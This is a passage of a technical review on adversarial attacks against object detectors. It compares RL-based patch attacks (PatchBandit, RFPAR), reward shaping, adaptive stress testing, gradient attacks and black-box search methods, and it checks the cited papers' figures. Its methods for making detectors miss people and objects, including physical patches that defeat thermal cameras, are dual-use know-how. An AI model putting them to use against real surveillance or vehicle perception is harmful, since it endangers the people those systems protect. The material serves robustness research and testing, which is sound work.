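Zhou and colleagues also tested patches trained on YOLOv5 against YOLOv3, DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, and the accuracy of all four fell markedly. The attack therefore doesn't depend on a weakness that only YOLOv5 has. But they had fine-tuned every detector on the same thermal dataset, which probably made the patches transfer more easily than they would to a detector trained on different data.

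#### Results in front of a camera

In a physical test, people carried the patch 1 to 10 metres from a thermal camera. The attack succeeded in 75.8% of cases indoors and 79.6% outdoors, compared with 68.3% in digital images. The higher physical rates do not mean that the patch works better in the real world, because all 224 labelled cases came from 112 frames of three videos, which show only a few people and places. The attack weakened when the viewing angle changed, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that patches covering the whole body from several sides might withstand this better.

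### PatchBandit: learning where to put a patch

PatchBandit treats one part of the attack, choosing the patch's position, as a bandit problem. This is a simpler form of reinforcement learning in which each choice earns a reward but does not change the situation for the next choice. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a player has to find out which machine pays best.

The program divides the image into a grid and describes each position ℓ with four numbers, φ(ℓ). They cover how close the position is to the nearest object and how much it overlaps with it, how varied the local texture is, and whether the position touches the image border. The bandit assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers plus random noise:

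r = w · φ(ℓ) + noise.

The four weights w are unknown, so the bandit keeps a probability distribution over them and updates it after every trial. To choose a position, it draws one set of weights from this distribution and takes the position with the highest predicted reward. This method, Thompson sampling, balances exploration against exploitation without a separate setting. Suppose the predicted reward is 0.30 at one position, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.20 at another, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the two estimates are independent, the second position has the higher predicted reward in about 26% of draws, because its estimate is uncertain enough that its true reward could be higher.

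After the bandit has chosen a position, a separate method improves the patch's texture. It creates several random variants of the patch, submits each to the detector and adjusts the texture towards the variants with higher rewards. The reward is the fall in the detector's highest confidence for the class that ranked first in the clean image. If the best reward does not improve for a set number of iterations, the program enlarges the patch.

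MohajerAnsari and colleagues calculate the closeness to an object from hand-drawn ground-truth boxes, so the attack as published needs more than the detector's outputs. A tester without labelled images could use the boxes the detector returns for the clean image, but would have to check that the results hold.

#### How far it counts as reinforcement learning

MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe the bandit as a lightweight method that avoids full reinforcement learning training. Its policy is a distribution over four weights, which the program learns anew for every image. Like RFPAR, the bandit has one-step episodes and doesn't plan a sequence of changes. If RFPAR counts as reinforcement learning, then choosing the position is also a simple case of it.

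The texture update is also closer to reinforcement learning than its name suggests. Natural evolution strategies, the method behind it, creates a variant a = θ + σε from the current patch θ, where ε is standard normal noise and σ is its scale. If one treats the variant as an action drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ, then

∇log π(a) = ε / σ.

REINFORCE multiplies this by the reward r, which gives rε/σ. PatchBandit standardises the rewards and averages rε over its variants, so it takes the same step apart from constants. PatchBandit adjusts the patch directly, while RFPAR adjusts a network that produces the changes.

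In this attack, a position's reward depends partly on the patch's texture and size, which change during the attack, so one of the bandit's assumptions doesn't hold. A good position tried early with a random texture may earn almost nothing, while a mediocre one tried later with a better and larger patch may earn much more. The bandit then credits the later position's features with progress that came from the texture.

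#### What the bandit adds to the results

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested PatchBandit on a one-stage convolutional detector (YOLOv5), a two-stage one (Faster R-CNN) and a transformer-based one (YOLOS). The last column gives the success rate of a version that ignores the four features and chooses positions by a simpler rule.

| Detector | Success rate | Median patch area | Success rate without features |
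|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 78.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 89.6% |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 8.3% | 61.3% |

The features did not improve the success rate on any detector by more than 0.1 percentage points. On Faster R-CNN they reduced the median number of queries from 353 to 177, but on YOLOv5 the version without them needed slightly fewer queries. Most of PatchBandit's success therefore seems to come from the texture updates and the growing patch.

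Letting the patch grow has a clearer benefit. A fixed patch of 160 by 160 pixels, which covers 14.8% of the image, succeeded on 71.1% of the YOLOv5 images, while an 80 by 80 patch succeeded on only 48.2%. The adaptive patch had a higher success rate than both, and its median area was little more than half that of the larger fixed patch. The larger fixed patch needed far fewer queries, however, so the choice depends on whether the tester cares more about patch size or the number of queries.

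These success rates cover only the class that ranked first in the clean image. All boxes of that class have to fall to 0.10 or below, which is strict, but the detector may still find every object of every other class. RFPAR's removal rate includes all objects above 0.5. The 77.5% and the 91% would therefore measure different things even if the thresholds were the same.

#### Conflicting query counts

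The paper gives two median query counts for the attack on YOLOv5, 1,079 and 49. For Faster R-CNN it gives 177 and 8. The figures fit together if the smaller ones count iterations, and each iteration uses 22 queries, with one more for the clean image:

22 × 49 + 1 = 1,079 and 22 × 8 + 1 = 177.

The fixed 160 by 160 pixel patch fits the same rule, with 6 iterations and 133 queries on YOLOv5 and 5 iterations and 111 queries on Faster R-CNN. The larger numbers are therefore very probably the true query counts.

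For YOLOS, the paper prints 290 in both places. This number does not fit the rule as a query count, but it could be an iteration count, which would mean the attack needed about 6,400 queries on a typical image. Results for a version that also evaluates transformed copies of the image support this reading. That version needed about 50% more queries than the standard one on YOLOv5, but the two versions' printed counts for YOLOS are almost the same. The transformer may therefore need many more queries to attack than the convolutional detectors, although the printed figures place it between them.

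MohajerAnsari and colleagues compare PatchBandit's 49 "calls" with the roughly 110,000 queries of an earlier black-box patch attack, and report a reduction of over three orders of magnitude. The reduction is about a factor of 100 if PatchBandit's 1,079 queries are counted instead. The earlier attack also produced one patch for many images, while PatchBandit has to start again on each image.

Enlarging the patch sooner halved the median number of queries on YOLOv5 to 529 and left the success rate unchanged at 77.7%. On YOLOS, the same change reduced the reported query count from 290 to 47.5 but raised the median patch area from 8.3% to 14.8%.

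Another column in the results gives the drop in confidence on Faster R-CNN as 0.075, although an attack succeeds only if confidence drops by at least 0.25. With a success rate of 89.7%, neither the average nor the median drop can be that small, so the column must measure something else or contain an error.

#### A small physical test

MohajerAnsari and colleagues also printed a patch for a bottle and photographed it under four conditions, at distances of 40 to 54 centimetres. Without the patch, YOLOv5 recognised the bottle with a confidence above 0.90. With the patch, its top prediction was "chair" (0.59) from the front and "television" (0.35) at a slight angle. On two other bottles the detector still predicted "bottle", with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but put the box in the wrong place.

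The attack failed on both new bottles by the criterion of the digital tests, because the confidence in the original class stayed well above 0.10. The patch did move the boxes, which a test based on IoU would count as an error. Four photographs are too few to estimate a success rate, and the distances are much shorter than those at which a vehicle's camera has to detect objects.

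## Sparse against shaped rewards: what has been measured

RFPAR, RLP and PatchBandit all reward the agent for lowering confidence scores, so their results can't show how much this reward contributes. Measuring that would require training the same agent against the same detector and changing only the reward, and none of the three papers includes such a comparison. The paper by Shi and colleagues, which has reward shaping in its title, is the most likely to include one, but Lin and colleagues don't mention any in their summary.

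RFPAR's ablation tests four versions that differ in memory and resets but use the same reward, so it does not compare sparse and shaped rewards. MohajerAnsari and colleagues came closer to that comparison by running 18 variants of PatchBandit, each with one setting changed. Two of these settings affect the reward. One averages the detector's confidence over transformed copies of the image, and the other penalizes conspicuous patches. On all three detectors, the success rates of these variants stayed within about two percentage points of the standard version's. But these variants still reward falling confidence, and the settings they list do not include a reward for success alone.

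### Reward comparisons in other vision tasks

Reward ablations have been reported for two attacks on video classifiers, and the results differ. *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (2023) uses one agent for the spatial part of the attack and another for the temporal part. With only a common reward based on the classifier's response, the attack fooled the classifier in 76.7% of cases and needed 3,780 queries on average. Adding three reward terms, each meant for one of the agents, raised the success rate to 100% and cut the average to 2,227 queries.

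In *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), additional terms of this kind made only a small difference. Most of the improvement came with the reward for attack progress, but the version without that reward also had no agent, so the gain includes any contribution from the agent. This ablation used only 20 videos. In both papers, even the simplest reward depended on the classifier's response, so neither ablation compares a shaped reward with a sparse one.

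*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) compares sparse and shaped rewards, but for a defence rather than an attack. Its agent gathers further observations of a scene so that a vision model can recognise a target despite an adversarial patch. The sparse reward is given only when the predicted probability of the target exceeds a threshold. An agent trained with it reached 88.6% accuracy on clean scenes, and attacks on it succeeded in 3% to 11% of cases. The sparse reward was therefore workable in this task, but the shaped reward gave better results on both measures.

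### How adaptive stress testing rewards its agent

The most detailed evidence comes from safety engineering. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely way for a simulated system to fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to an aircraft collision avoidance system. They explain that engineers need to know which failures are likely, because some failure is almost always possible. For example, another car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment.

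The agent controls the disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements and the noise in a car's sensors, and treats the simulator as a black box. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set out the reward. For a car approaching a crosswalk, it has three cases:

| Situation | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits the pedestrian | 0 | Makes failure the best outcome |
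| Time runs out without a collision | −α − βd | Penalizes a miss, but a near miss less |
| Any other step | −M(a) | Penalizes unlikely disturbances |

Here d is the final distance between car and pedestrian, and M(a) measures how far the disturbance a lies from the expected one. The bonus for failure is avoiding the large penalty α. The distance term is an optional heuristic that guides the agent before it finds its first collision. With α = 10,000 and β = 1,000, a run that misses by 1 metre has a final reward of −11,000, and one that misses by 6 metres has −16,000. Without the distance term, both have −10,000, so the reward doesn't reflect that the first came closer.

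Anyone who reimplements the reward should check the signs. Koren and colleagues print negative values for α and β in the crosswalk example, although the formula already subtracts both terms. If the formula were used with those values, a miss would earn a large positive reward.

In an attack on a detector, the collision corresponds to a successful attack, the likelihood term to a penalty for distortion, and the distance term to the detector's remaining confidence. The distance term applies only to runs that end without a collision, so it cannot change which of two collisions scores higher. If α is larger than the total penalty for unlikely disturbances, every collision also scores higher than every miss. A detector attack could copy this reward by subtracting the remaining confidence only when an episode ends without success. A failed attack could then never score above a successful one, as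 it can when the agent is rewarded for every fall in confidence.

### Removing the distance term

In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020), Koren and Kochenderfer tested the method without the heuristic. The likelihood term remains, but it doesn't guide the agent toward a collision. Because a well-developed system fails only after unlikely disturbances, the term can even steer the agent away from failures.

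They compared three search methods. The first trained a neural network with PPO, the algorithm that Domico and colleagues use. The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and extends the branches with the best estimated returns. The third was Go-Explore, which was developed for games with very rare rewards. Each method ran for 100 iterations with a batch size of 500.

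| Scenario | Distance term | Pedestrian's starting position | Steps | PPO | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | −4 m | 50 | Collision | Collision | Collision |
| Medium | No | −6 m | 50 | None | Collision | Collision |
| Hard | No | −6 m | 100 | None | None | Collision |

PPO found the most likely collisions of the three methods in the easy scenario, where the reward included the distance term, but found none in the medium scenario, where it did not. The scenarios also differ in where the pedestrian starts, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of shaping. Koren and Kochenderfer designed the easy one so that the average action leads to a collision, while the medium one requires unlikely actions. PPO might therefore have found collisions in the easy scenario even without the distance term, or failed in the medium one even with it.

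The medium and hard scenarios give a cleaner comparison. Both lack the distance term and start from the same position, but the hard scenario divides the same five seconds into 100 steps instead of 50, which was enough to make tree search fail. This suggests that sparse rewards also become harder to use in attacks on detectors as episodes get longer.

#### How Go-Explore copes with a sparse reward

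Go-Explore keeps a pool of situations it has reached. In this version, each entry records a step number, a rounded action, and the sequence of actions that led there. The program picks an entry, repeats its actions to return to that situation, and then continues with random actions. It is more likely to pick entries that have high estimated value or that it has rarely visited. The search can therefore build on earlier progress through the simulation without a reward that measures distance to failure.

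In a second phase, called the "backward algorithm", a policy first trains from the last step of the collision that the search found. The starting point then moves back one step at a time until the policy can produce the whole sequence. This phase made the collisions more likely in every case where a method had found one. However, it used another 100 iterations with ten times the batch size, so part of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

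RFPAR's memory resembles the first phase of Go-Explore, but it keeps only the image with the highest reward, and under a success-only reward all unsuccessful images would tie at 0. Go-Explore keeps many starting points before its first success. An attack on a detector could easily do the same, because the program can store any perturbed image and return to it without new queries. The attack could still need many queries, since most of the stored images would not lead to success.

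*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) describes a way to reduce the compute such a search needs. The method first looks for failures in a simple simulator that takes little compute, then uses them as starting demonstrations for the backward algorithm in a high-fidelity simulator that takes more. Some of these failures exist only because the simple simulator is inaccurate, so the second stage also has to test whether they occur in the high-fidelity one. A tester could similarly search for successful attacks on a local detector and use them to start training against a remote one.

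### The reward also decides which failures the agent finds

Changing the reward can affect the kinds of failures a search finds, as well as its success rate. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward because searches using the standard version kept finding similar collisions that the car could not have avoided.

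Corso and colleagues first changed the reward by using a set of formal driving rules to decide whether the car had behaved improperly. A collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken the rules in a large enough share of the time steps, and this share replaced the distance term. After training, they drew 1,000 action sequences from each policy. With the standard reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. With the new one, it had broken the rules at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time. Because they changed both the definition of failure and the term that guided the policy towards it, the experiment doesn't show which change caused the difference.

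The second change added a bonus for collisions or close approaches whose paths differed from those already found. The simulation had two cars and two pedestrians, and tree search ran for the same number of iterations with each reward:

| Type of failure | Standard reward | With bonus for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
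| Car comes too close to the other car | 0 | 6 |

Both searches returned 25 failures, the maximum that Corso and colleagues had asked for, so the totals can't show which reward makes failures easier to find, but the types of failure clearly differ. Both rewards included the distance term, so this is a comparison of two shaped rewards. The difference is still relevant to attacks on detectors, where two rewards could produce the same removal rate by erasing different objects. A comparison of rewards should therefore record the class, size and starting confidence of each removed object as well as the number removed.

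### A sparse reward on a perception system

In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki, Itkina and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to a self-driving car's perception system. The system receives point clouds from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. A detector finds vehicles in each point cloud, a tracker follows them over time, and a third model predicts where they will go.

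The agent chose among simulated rain rates and random seeds, which determined how raindrops disturbed the laser beams. A failure occurred when the tracker lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or when the predicted final position was wrong by more than 15 metres. The reward had a term for the likelihood of each disturbance and a large penalty for ending without a failure, but no term for progress towards a failure, so a tracking error of 1.9 metres earned no more than one of 0.1 metres.

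Delecki and colleagues tested 123 driving scenes recorded in clear weather. They used tree search with up to 2,000 iterations per scene and compared it with random search, which had the same number of iterations:

| Rain and type of failure | Scenes with a failure, tree search | Scenes with a failure, random search |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, tracking or prediction | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| Lighter rain, tracking or prediction | 31.7% | 22.1% |
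| Lighter rain, prediction only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

A search with a sparse reward can thus find more failures than random search, even in a system built around a detector. Random search already succeeded in more than a fifth of the scenes, so the agent often had a success to learn from. Successes would be much rarer in a crowded image where the attack has to remove every object. Tree search also took an average of 90 minutes per scene, against 60 for random search, so its lead could shrink if both had the same time.

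An adapted adversarial attack that uses the detector's internal features caused failures in 69.1% of the scenes by removing 8.1% of the laser points on the affected vehicle, compared with 0.04% for tree search in heavy rain. It found no prediction failures because it made vehicles disappear from the detector's output before the system could predict their paths. The experiment did not test tree search with a progress term, so it can't show whether shaping would have raised tree search's result above 51.2%.

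### When the model hides its scores

Under decision-based access, the designer has to find a measure of progress other than confidence or use a sparse reward.

SegPAR, which attacks segmentation models without access to their scores, counts pixels whose label changes. Song, Go and colleagues show how this count can fail in an attack that builds up changes over several rounds. If the reward counts every label that differs from the previous round, it also increases when a mislabelled pixel returns to its original class or moves from one wrong class to another. Suppose a change newly mislabels 30 pixels, restores 20 to their original class and moves 10 between wrong classes. The reward counts all 60 pixels, although the number of mislabelled pixels has risen by only 10.

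Their "discrepancy reward" counts only this net increase, so the agent gains nothing by switching pixels back and forth. A detector attack could count missing objects in the same way and subtract any that reappear.

The results do not show that the corrected reward is better in general. The corrected reward is the strict one, and the whole-image agent did worse with it on Cityscapes. In the main comparison with the adapted RFPAR, SegPAR changes both the reward and the agent's view of the image, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

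#### Starting from a successful attack

*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by working backwards. Its attack on image classifiers starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, typically with a very large perturbation, and restores parts of it to their original values. The attacker can measure progress without querying the classifier by counting the colour values that still differ from the clean image.

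One decision by the agent proceeds as follows:

1. The agent observes how many values are still altered, how many queries remain and how well its recent actions worked.
2. It chooses one of seven actions, each of which combines a rule for ordering the altered values with a group size.
3. The program divides the altered values into groups and restores one group at a time, with one query for each.
4. If the label is still wrong, the program keeps the restoration. Otherwise it undoes it.
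5. After at most 32 queries, the agent receives its reward and chooses again.

The main part of the reward is the number of restored values divided by the number the program tried to restore. Suppose 1,000 of 3,000 altered values remain and the program tests 32 groups of two. If it successfully restores 20 groups, this part is 40/64, or 0.625. A weight that increases as the attack progresses halves this to 0.31 at this stage. The reward also includes bonuses for progress late in the attack or after a series of failures, and a small penalty when nothing succeeds. Zhou, He and colleagues set the formula's separate query penalty to zero, so queries affect the reward only through the number of attempted restorations.

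The reward measures how small the perturbation has become rather than whether the image fools the classifier, because every image the program keeps already fools it.

The table compares RLGPA with SparseEvo, an earlier attack that also has access only to labels and chooses which changes to keep by evolutionary search. An attack counts as successful if it alters no more than the stated share of colour values.

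| Classifier and goal | Limit | Queries | RLGPA | SparseEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, one particular wrong class | 5% | 1,000 | 24% | 90% |
| | | 2,000 | 99% | 95% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, one particular wrong class | 1% | 10,000 | 45.5% | 20% |
| | | 20,000 | 88.5% | 71.5% |
| ViT, ImageNet, any wrong class | 0.5% | 2,000 | 51.5% | 74% |
| | | 5,000 | 98% | 93% |

RLGPA does better with the full query budget but can be far worse with half of it. Zhou, He and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to learn over a series of images. The group sizes are probably another cause, because the largest groups contain about 0.4% of the remaining altered values. If nearly all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image differ at the start, reducing them to 5% takes roughly 600 queries even when every restoration succeeds, so a budget of 1,000 leaves little room for failures.

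Zhou, He and colleagues trained the agent on 40 images, froze it and tested it on 20 others. Training reduced the median number of altered values from 165 to 23, and the result improved on all 20 images. But on a separate set of 100 images, always using one well-chosen action worked about as well as the trained agent.

#### An ablation that changes only the reward

*RLGPA* also includes an experiment that keeps the agent and images fixed and varies the reward. Success here means altering at most 1% of the values on CIFAR-10 while reaching a particular wrong class:

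| Reward | Success rate | Median altered values |
|---|---|---|
| Restored values per query | 56% | 24 |
| Full reward with weights and bonuses | 59% | 24.5 |
| Full reward without stall bonus | 52% | 29 |
| Full reward without phase weights | 49% | 31 |
| Full reward without late bonus | 47% | 31 |

The simplest reward, which has none of the full reward's parts, did about as well as the full reward, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.84). Zhou, He and colleagues do not claim that the full reward is better. Yet removing one part of the full reward made the attack worse. Ablations that only remove parts from a finished design can therefore exaggerate the value of those parts, so they should also include the simplest reward that could work.

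Both leading rewards measure progress at every decision, so this experiment doesn't test a sparse reward either. It also doesn't involve detectors. A label-only attack on a detector could start from a heavily altered image in which the original objects are undetected, and restore pixels as long as the objects stay undetected. Each test would still take one query, but a single restoration could make any of several objects detectable again, so the program would probably have to reject more restorations than with a classifier.

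### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use one detector, one set of actions, one learning algorithm and the same total number of queries, including those for training. The agent should make many small changes per episode, because potential-based shaping cannot guide an agent whose episodes have only one step. Three versions would differ only in their rewards:

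- Success-only: a reward of 1 when the last of the original objects disappears, and 0 otherwise.
- Confidence-drop: the same reward for success, plus the fall in total confidence at each step.
- Potential-based: the same reward for success, plus potential-based shaping, with minus the remaining confidence as the potential and 0 at the end of the episode.

With γ = 1, the last two rewards differ only in the final step of an episode, so any difference in their results comes from that step. All three agents should observe how many steps remain, because the potential-based reward changes abruptly at the step limit.

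The experiment should omit the rule, used by Domico and colleagues, of keeping only changes that lower confidence, because it would let confidence scores guide the success-only agent even though its reward does not depend on them. All the agents may observe the scores, since the experiment compares rewards rather than access to scores. The rewards differ in size, so each needs its own learning rate, tuned with equal effort on separate images.

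The comparison should include an untrained policy alongside the three versions. If that policy never clears an image within the training budget, the success-only agent will probably receive no reward to learn from, and the result is known in advance. The test set should therefore include images with one object, which should be easier to clear, as well as crowded ones.

The number of random seeds matters because training results vary from seed to seed. Suppose the success rate has a standard deviation of four percentage points across seeds. With three seeds per reward, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so a measured gain of five points could easily be chance. With ten seeds per reward, the standard error is about 1.8 points, and the same gain would be fairly convincing.

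The main measure should be the share of new images that the agent clears completely, recorded at several points during training. The removal rate and the total fall in confidence help to explain the result:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Both shaped versions clear more images throughout | Shaping helps the agent find attacks that it otherwise misses within this budget |
| They lead early, but the success-only version catches up | Shaping saves queries but does not make the final attack stronger |
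| Confidence-drop lowers scores the most but clears fewer images than potential-based | The confidence reward has changed the agent's goal |
| Confidence-drop clears more images than potential-based | Leaving the final potential uncorrected helps learning more than it distorts the goal |
| All three match one another and beat the untrained policy | A reward for success is sufficient for these images |
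| None beats the untrained policy | The agent has not learned, so the experiment can't compare the rewards |

The results should also be separated by the number of objects per image. If shaping helps mainly because success is otherwise too rare to learn from, its advantage should be small on images with one object and grow with the number of objects the attack must hide from the detector. An equal advantage on all images would suggest another cause, such as a reward scale that suits the learning algorithm better.

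## Comparing the method with gradient-based and other attacks

A tester who has the detector's weights can calculate directly how to change an image to fool it, and one who doesn't can use search methods that involve no learning. Even with a well-designed reward, whether reinforcement learning is worth using depends on whether the agent finds attacks that these methods miss or succeeds with fewer queries.

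### How a gradient attack works

A gradient attack starts with a loss, a number that rises as the detector's output gets worse. For a vanishing attack, the loss could be minus the sum of the scores of all candidate boxes that overlap an object. The attacker differentiates this loss with respect to every colour value in the image and moves each value a small step in the direction that raises the loss:

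xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α sign(∇L(xₖ))].

Here α is the step size, "sign" keeps only whether each derivative is positive or negative, and Π projects the image back into the permitted range. Suppose a colour value starts at 100 out of 255, can change by at most 8, and the step size is 3. If the derivative stays positive, the value goes to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108.

The loss covers every overlapping candidate, so each step works against both box A and box B in the street photograph, and B is less likely to take A's place. Each step also uses far more information than a query gives an agent. For a 640 by 640 pixel colour image, one backward pass through the detector yields about 1.2 million derivatives, while a query gives the agent a single reward to learn from.

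DAG, an early gradient-based attack by Xie and colleagues (2017), lowers the probability of the correct class in the regions that a two-stage detector proposes, so it can't directly attack a detector without such proposals. Newer attacks calculate their loss from outputs that all detectors have. *NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2025) selects the predicted boxes that best fit each object. Its loss pushes the corners of these boxes towards the corner of the image, lowers the score of the true class and raises that of the background. Another term steers the perturbation towards fine texture and away from broad shapes, to make it more effective and harder to see.

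With 50 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255, NumbOD lowered the mAP@50 of a Faster R-CNN model on COCO from 51.0% to 0.4%. Under the same limit, DAG lowered it to 3.4%, and PGD, which repeats the basic step above, lowered it to 4.0%. FGSM, which takes only one step, lowered it to 17.8%. A single gradient step therefore causes most of the damage, and repeating it accounts for most of the rest.

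### The loss matters as much as the reward does

AFOG, which Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, adds a second quantity to the optimization. Besides the perturbation P, it learns a map A that amplifies or weakens the perturbation at each pixel:

x_adv = Π[x + A ⊙ P],

where ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. A starts at 1 everywhere, P starts as random noise, and both follow the gradient of the same loss. The loss rises as the detector loses confidence in the boxes and classes it originally predicted, so the attack doesn't need hand-drawn labels. The map improved the attack by 15.1% on average over twelve transformer-based detectors. A reimplementation should check the direction of the steps, because the paper's formulas add the gradient term while its pseudocode subtracts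 it.

Yahn and colleagues also tested a version called AFOG-V, whose loss pushes the detector towards an empty list of objects. The table gives results on COCO after ten steps with a limit of 0.031, or 8/255:

| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP after AFOG | mAP after AFOG-V | Seconds per image, AFOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 1.5 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4% | 18.1% | 1.6% | 2.4 |
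| Swin-L | 56.8% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 7.1 |
| DETA | 62.9% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 13.2 |
| EVA | 62.1% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 54.3 |

DETA looks fairly robust under the general loss but loses nearly all its accuracy under the vanishing loss, even though the attacker's access and the limit are the same in both cases. A gradient attack may therefore perform poorly because of a badly chosen loss, as an agent may because of a badly chosen reward.

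AFOG also works on older convolutional detectors, though not always better than earlier attacks. On YOLOv3, it reduced mAP on Pascal VOC from 83.4% to 2.3%, while TOG, an earlier gradient attack, reduced it to 0.6%. The paper's text instead gives AFOG's result as 2.6%, which is also higher than TOG's.

Gradient-based attacks take 10 to 50 steps per image, whereas RFPAR needs more than 1,200 queries. Each step takes more computation than a query because it includes a backward pass, but the difference is still large. A tester who has the detector's weights therefore has little reason to start with a reinforcement learning agent.

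### Where gradients are missing or misleading

The clearest case for an agent is a closed model, whose gradients the attacker can't compute.

Gradients can also be missing even when the tester has the weights, because the detector may be only one part of the system under test. For example, a tester might move objects around a simulated street, which a renderer turns into an image. In a simple renderer, each pixel takes its colour from whichever object is in front. A tiny movement usually leaves every pixel unchanged, while a slightly larger one makes some pixels change colour abruptly. The derivative is therefore usually zero and doesn't show where to move the object. An agent can still learn from the detector's response, as the agents in adaptive stress testing do. The tester could also use a renderer that produces smooth gradients, but the attack might then exploit differences between the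 two renderers.

NMS is a smaller obstacle. It has no useful gradient, but an attacker who has the model's weights can compute the loss from the candidate detections before NMS is applied.

A model's gradients may also point in directions that don't help an attacker. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, found this in image classifiers. They used reinforcement learning to train the classifiers, then attacked them with ordinary methods. On CIFAR-10, a small network kept only 5% accuracy under PGD after standard training, but 56% after training with rewards. The reward-trained network's gradients were smaller and changed direction erratically, so PGD's steps made little progress.

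The network had not become robust to the same degree. Perturbations computed on a normally trained network still fooled it, so harmful images existed that PGD had failed to find. An attack that uses only the model's outputs, whether or not it learns, can reveal this problem. If it succeeds where a gradient attack with the same limit fails, the gradient attack's results overstate the model's robustness.

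### Transfer from a substitute detector

An attacker without access to the target's gradients can compute a perturbation on another detector, the substitute, and submit the result to the target. This needs no queries to the target during the search, but it works well only if the two detectors have similar weaknesses.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, tested three such methods with Faster R-CNN as the substitute. They compared them with perturbations from their own attack, PRFA, which had also attacked Faster R-CNN but through queries alone. The table gives the mAP of each detector on these images:

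| Detector | Clean | Three gradient-based transfer attacks | PRFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (the substitute) | 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.21 |
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.39 to 0.51 | 0.30 |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.42 to 0.51 | 0.27 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.45 | 0.40 to 0.43 | 0.22 |

The gradient attacks nearly destroyed the accuracy of the substitute, Faster R-CNN, but had much less effect on the other detectors. PRFA did less damage to Faster R-CNN but transferred far better. When PRFA queried YOLOv3 directly, it left an mAP of 0.24, and its perturbations transferred from Faster R-CNN did slightly more damage. This is plausibly because a gradient attack exploits details of one network, while PRFA's coarse rectangles disturb features that many networks use.

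Attacks transfer better between detectors with the same backbone, the network that extracts features from the image. Liang, Li and colleagues (2022) looked at more than 40 detectors in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* and found that over 80% used ResNet-family backbones. A substitute with a ResNet backbone is therefore a reasonable choice when the target is unknown, but the attacker can't be sure it will match.

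### Searching without a policy

Attacks that query the target without training a policy are the most relevant comparison for an agent, because they work with the same access. PRFA is a random search. It receives the final boxes and the score of the top class for each, and proceeds as follows:

1. It picks random squares near the detected objects, four at first and fewer later.
2. It adds a perturbation to each square and reverses its sign in one half, so that the halves change in opposite directions.
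3. It queries the detector and keeps the change if the attack's score improves.

Liang, Wu and colleagues reverse the sign because they observed that a detector is more likely to split an object into several wrong boxes when neighbouring parts of the object change differently. On Faster R-CNN, adding the reversal to the basic search lowered the remaining mAP and the number of queries.

PRFA's lead over Square Attack, which was designed for classifiers, is modest. With at most 4,000 queries and an L∞ limit of 0.05, PRFA reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN to 0.21, while Square Attack reduced it to 0.28. On YOLOv3, PRFA reduced mAP to 0.24 and Square Attack reduced it to 0.25. Square Attack did better on FCOS, with 0.21 against PRFA's 0.23. These figures come from only 100 images.

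#### A genetic search with a head start

GARSDC, the attack by Liang, Li and colleagues, keeps two candidate perturbations, combines and mutates them within small random regions, and favours the better results. Its objective is to remove correct detections and preserve false ones, so that the false boxes hinder new correct ones.

GARSDC starts its search from two perturbations produced by gradient attacks on Faster R-CNN and SSD, two substitute detectors with different backbones, so it is partly a transfer attack. In an ablation, starting PRFA from a transferred perturbation reduced the attacked GFL detector's mAP from 0.31 to 0.21. On YOLOX, whose backbone is of a different type, mAP stayed at 0.31.

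With both initial perturbations, GARSDC reduced the mAP of GFL to 0.16 and that of YOLOX to 0.23. On average across six detectors, it left mAP 0.12 lower than PRFA did and used 980 fewer queries. The results show that queries fell by about 1,000, from roughly 3,550 to 2,540, not "by about 1000 times" as the abstract states.

GARSDC also comes close to a gradient attack on one detector. Yahn and colleagues list 6.0% mAP for GARSDC on DETR-R50, compared with 4.1% for AFOG. However, GARSDC had a looser limit, 0.05 instead of 0.031, and needed over 3,000 iterations instead of ten.

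#### Attacking the pixels that cause a detection

Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, first look for a small set of pixels that lets the detector find the object even when they mask the rest of the image. Their attack, BlackCAtt, then changes only pixels in this set. In 62% of the detections they examined on COCO, part of the set lay outside the object's box, so an attack that searches only inside the boxes can miss pixels that matter.

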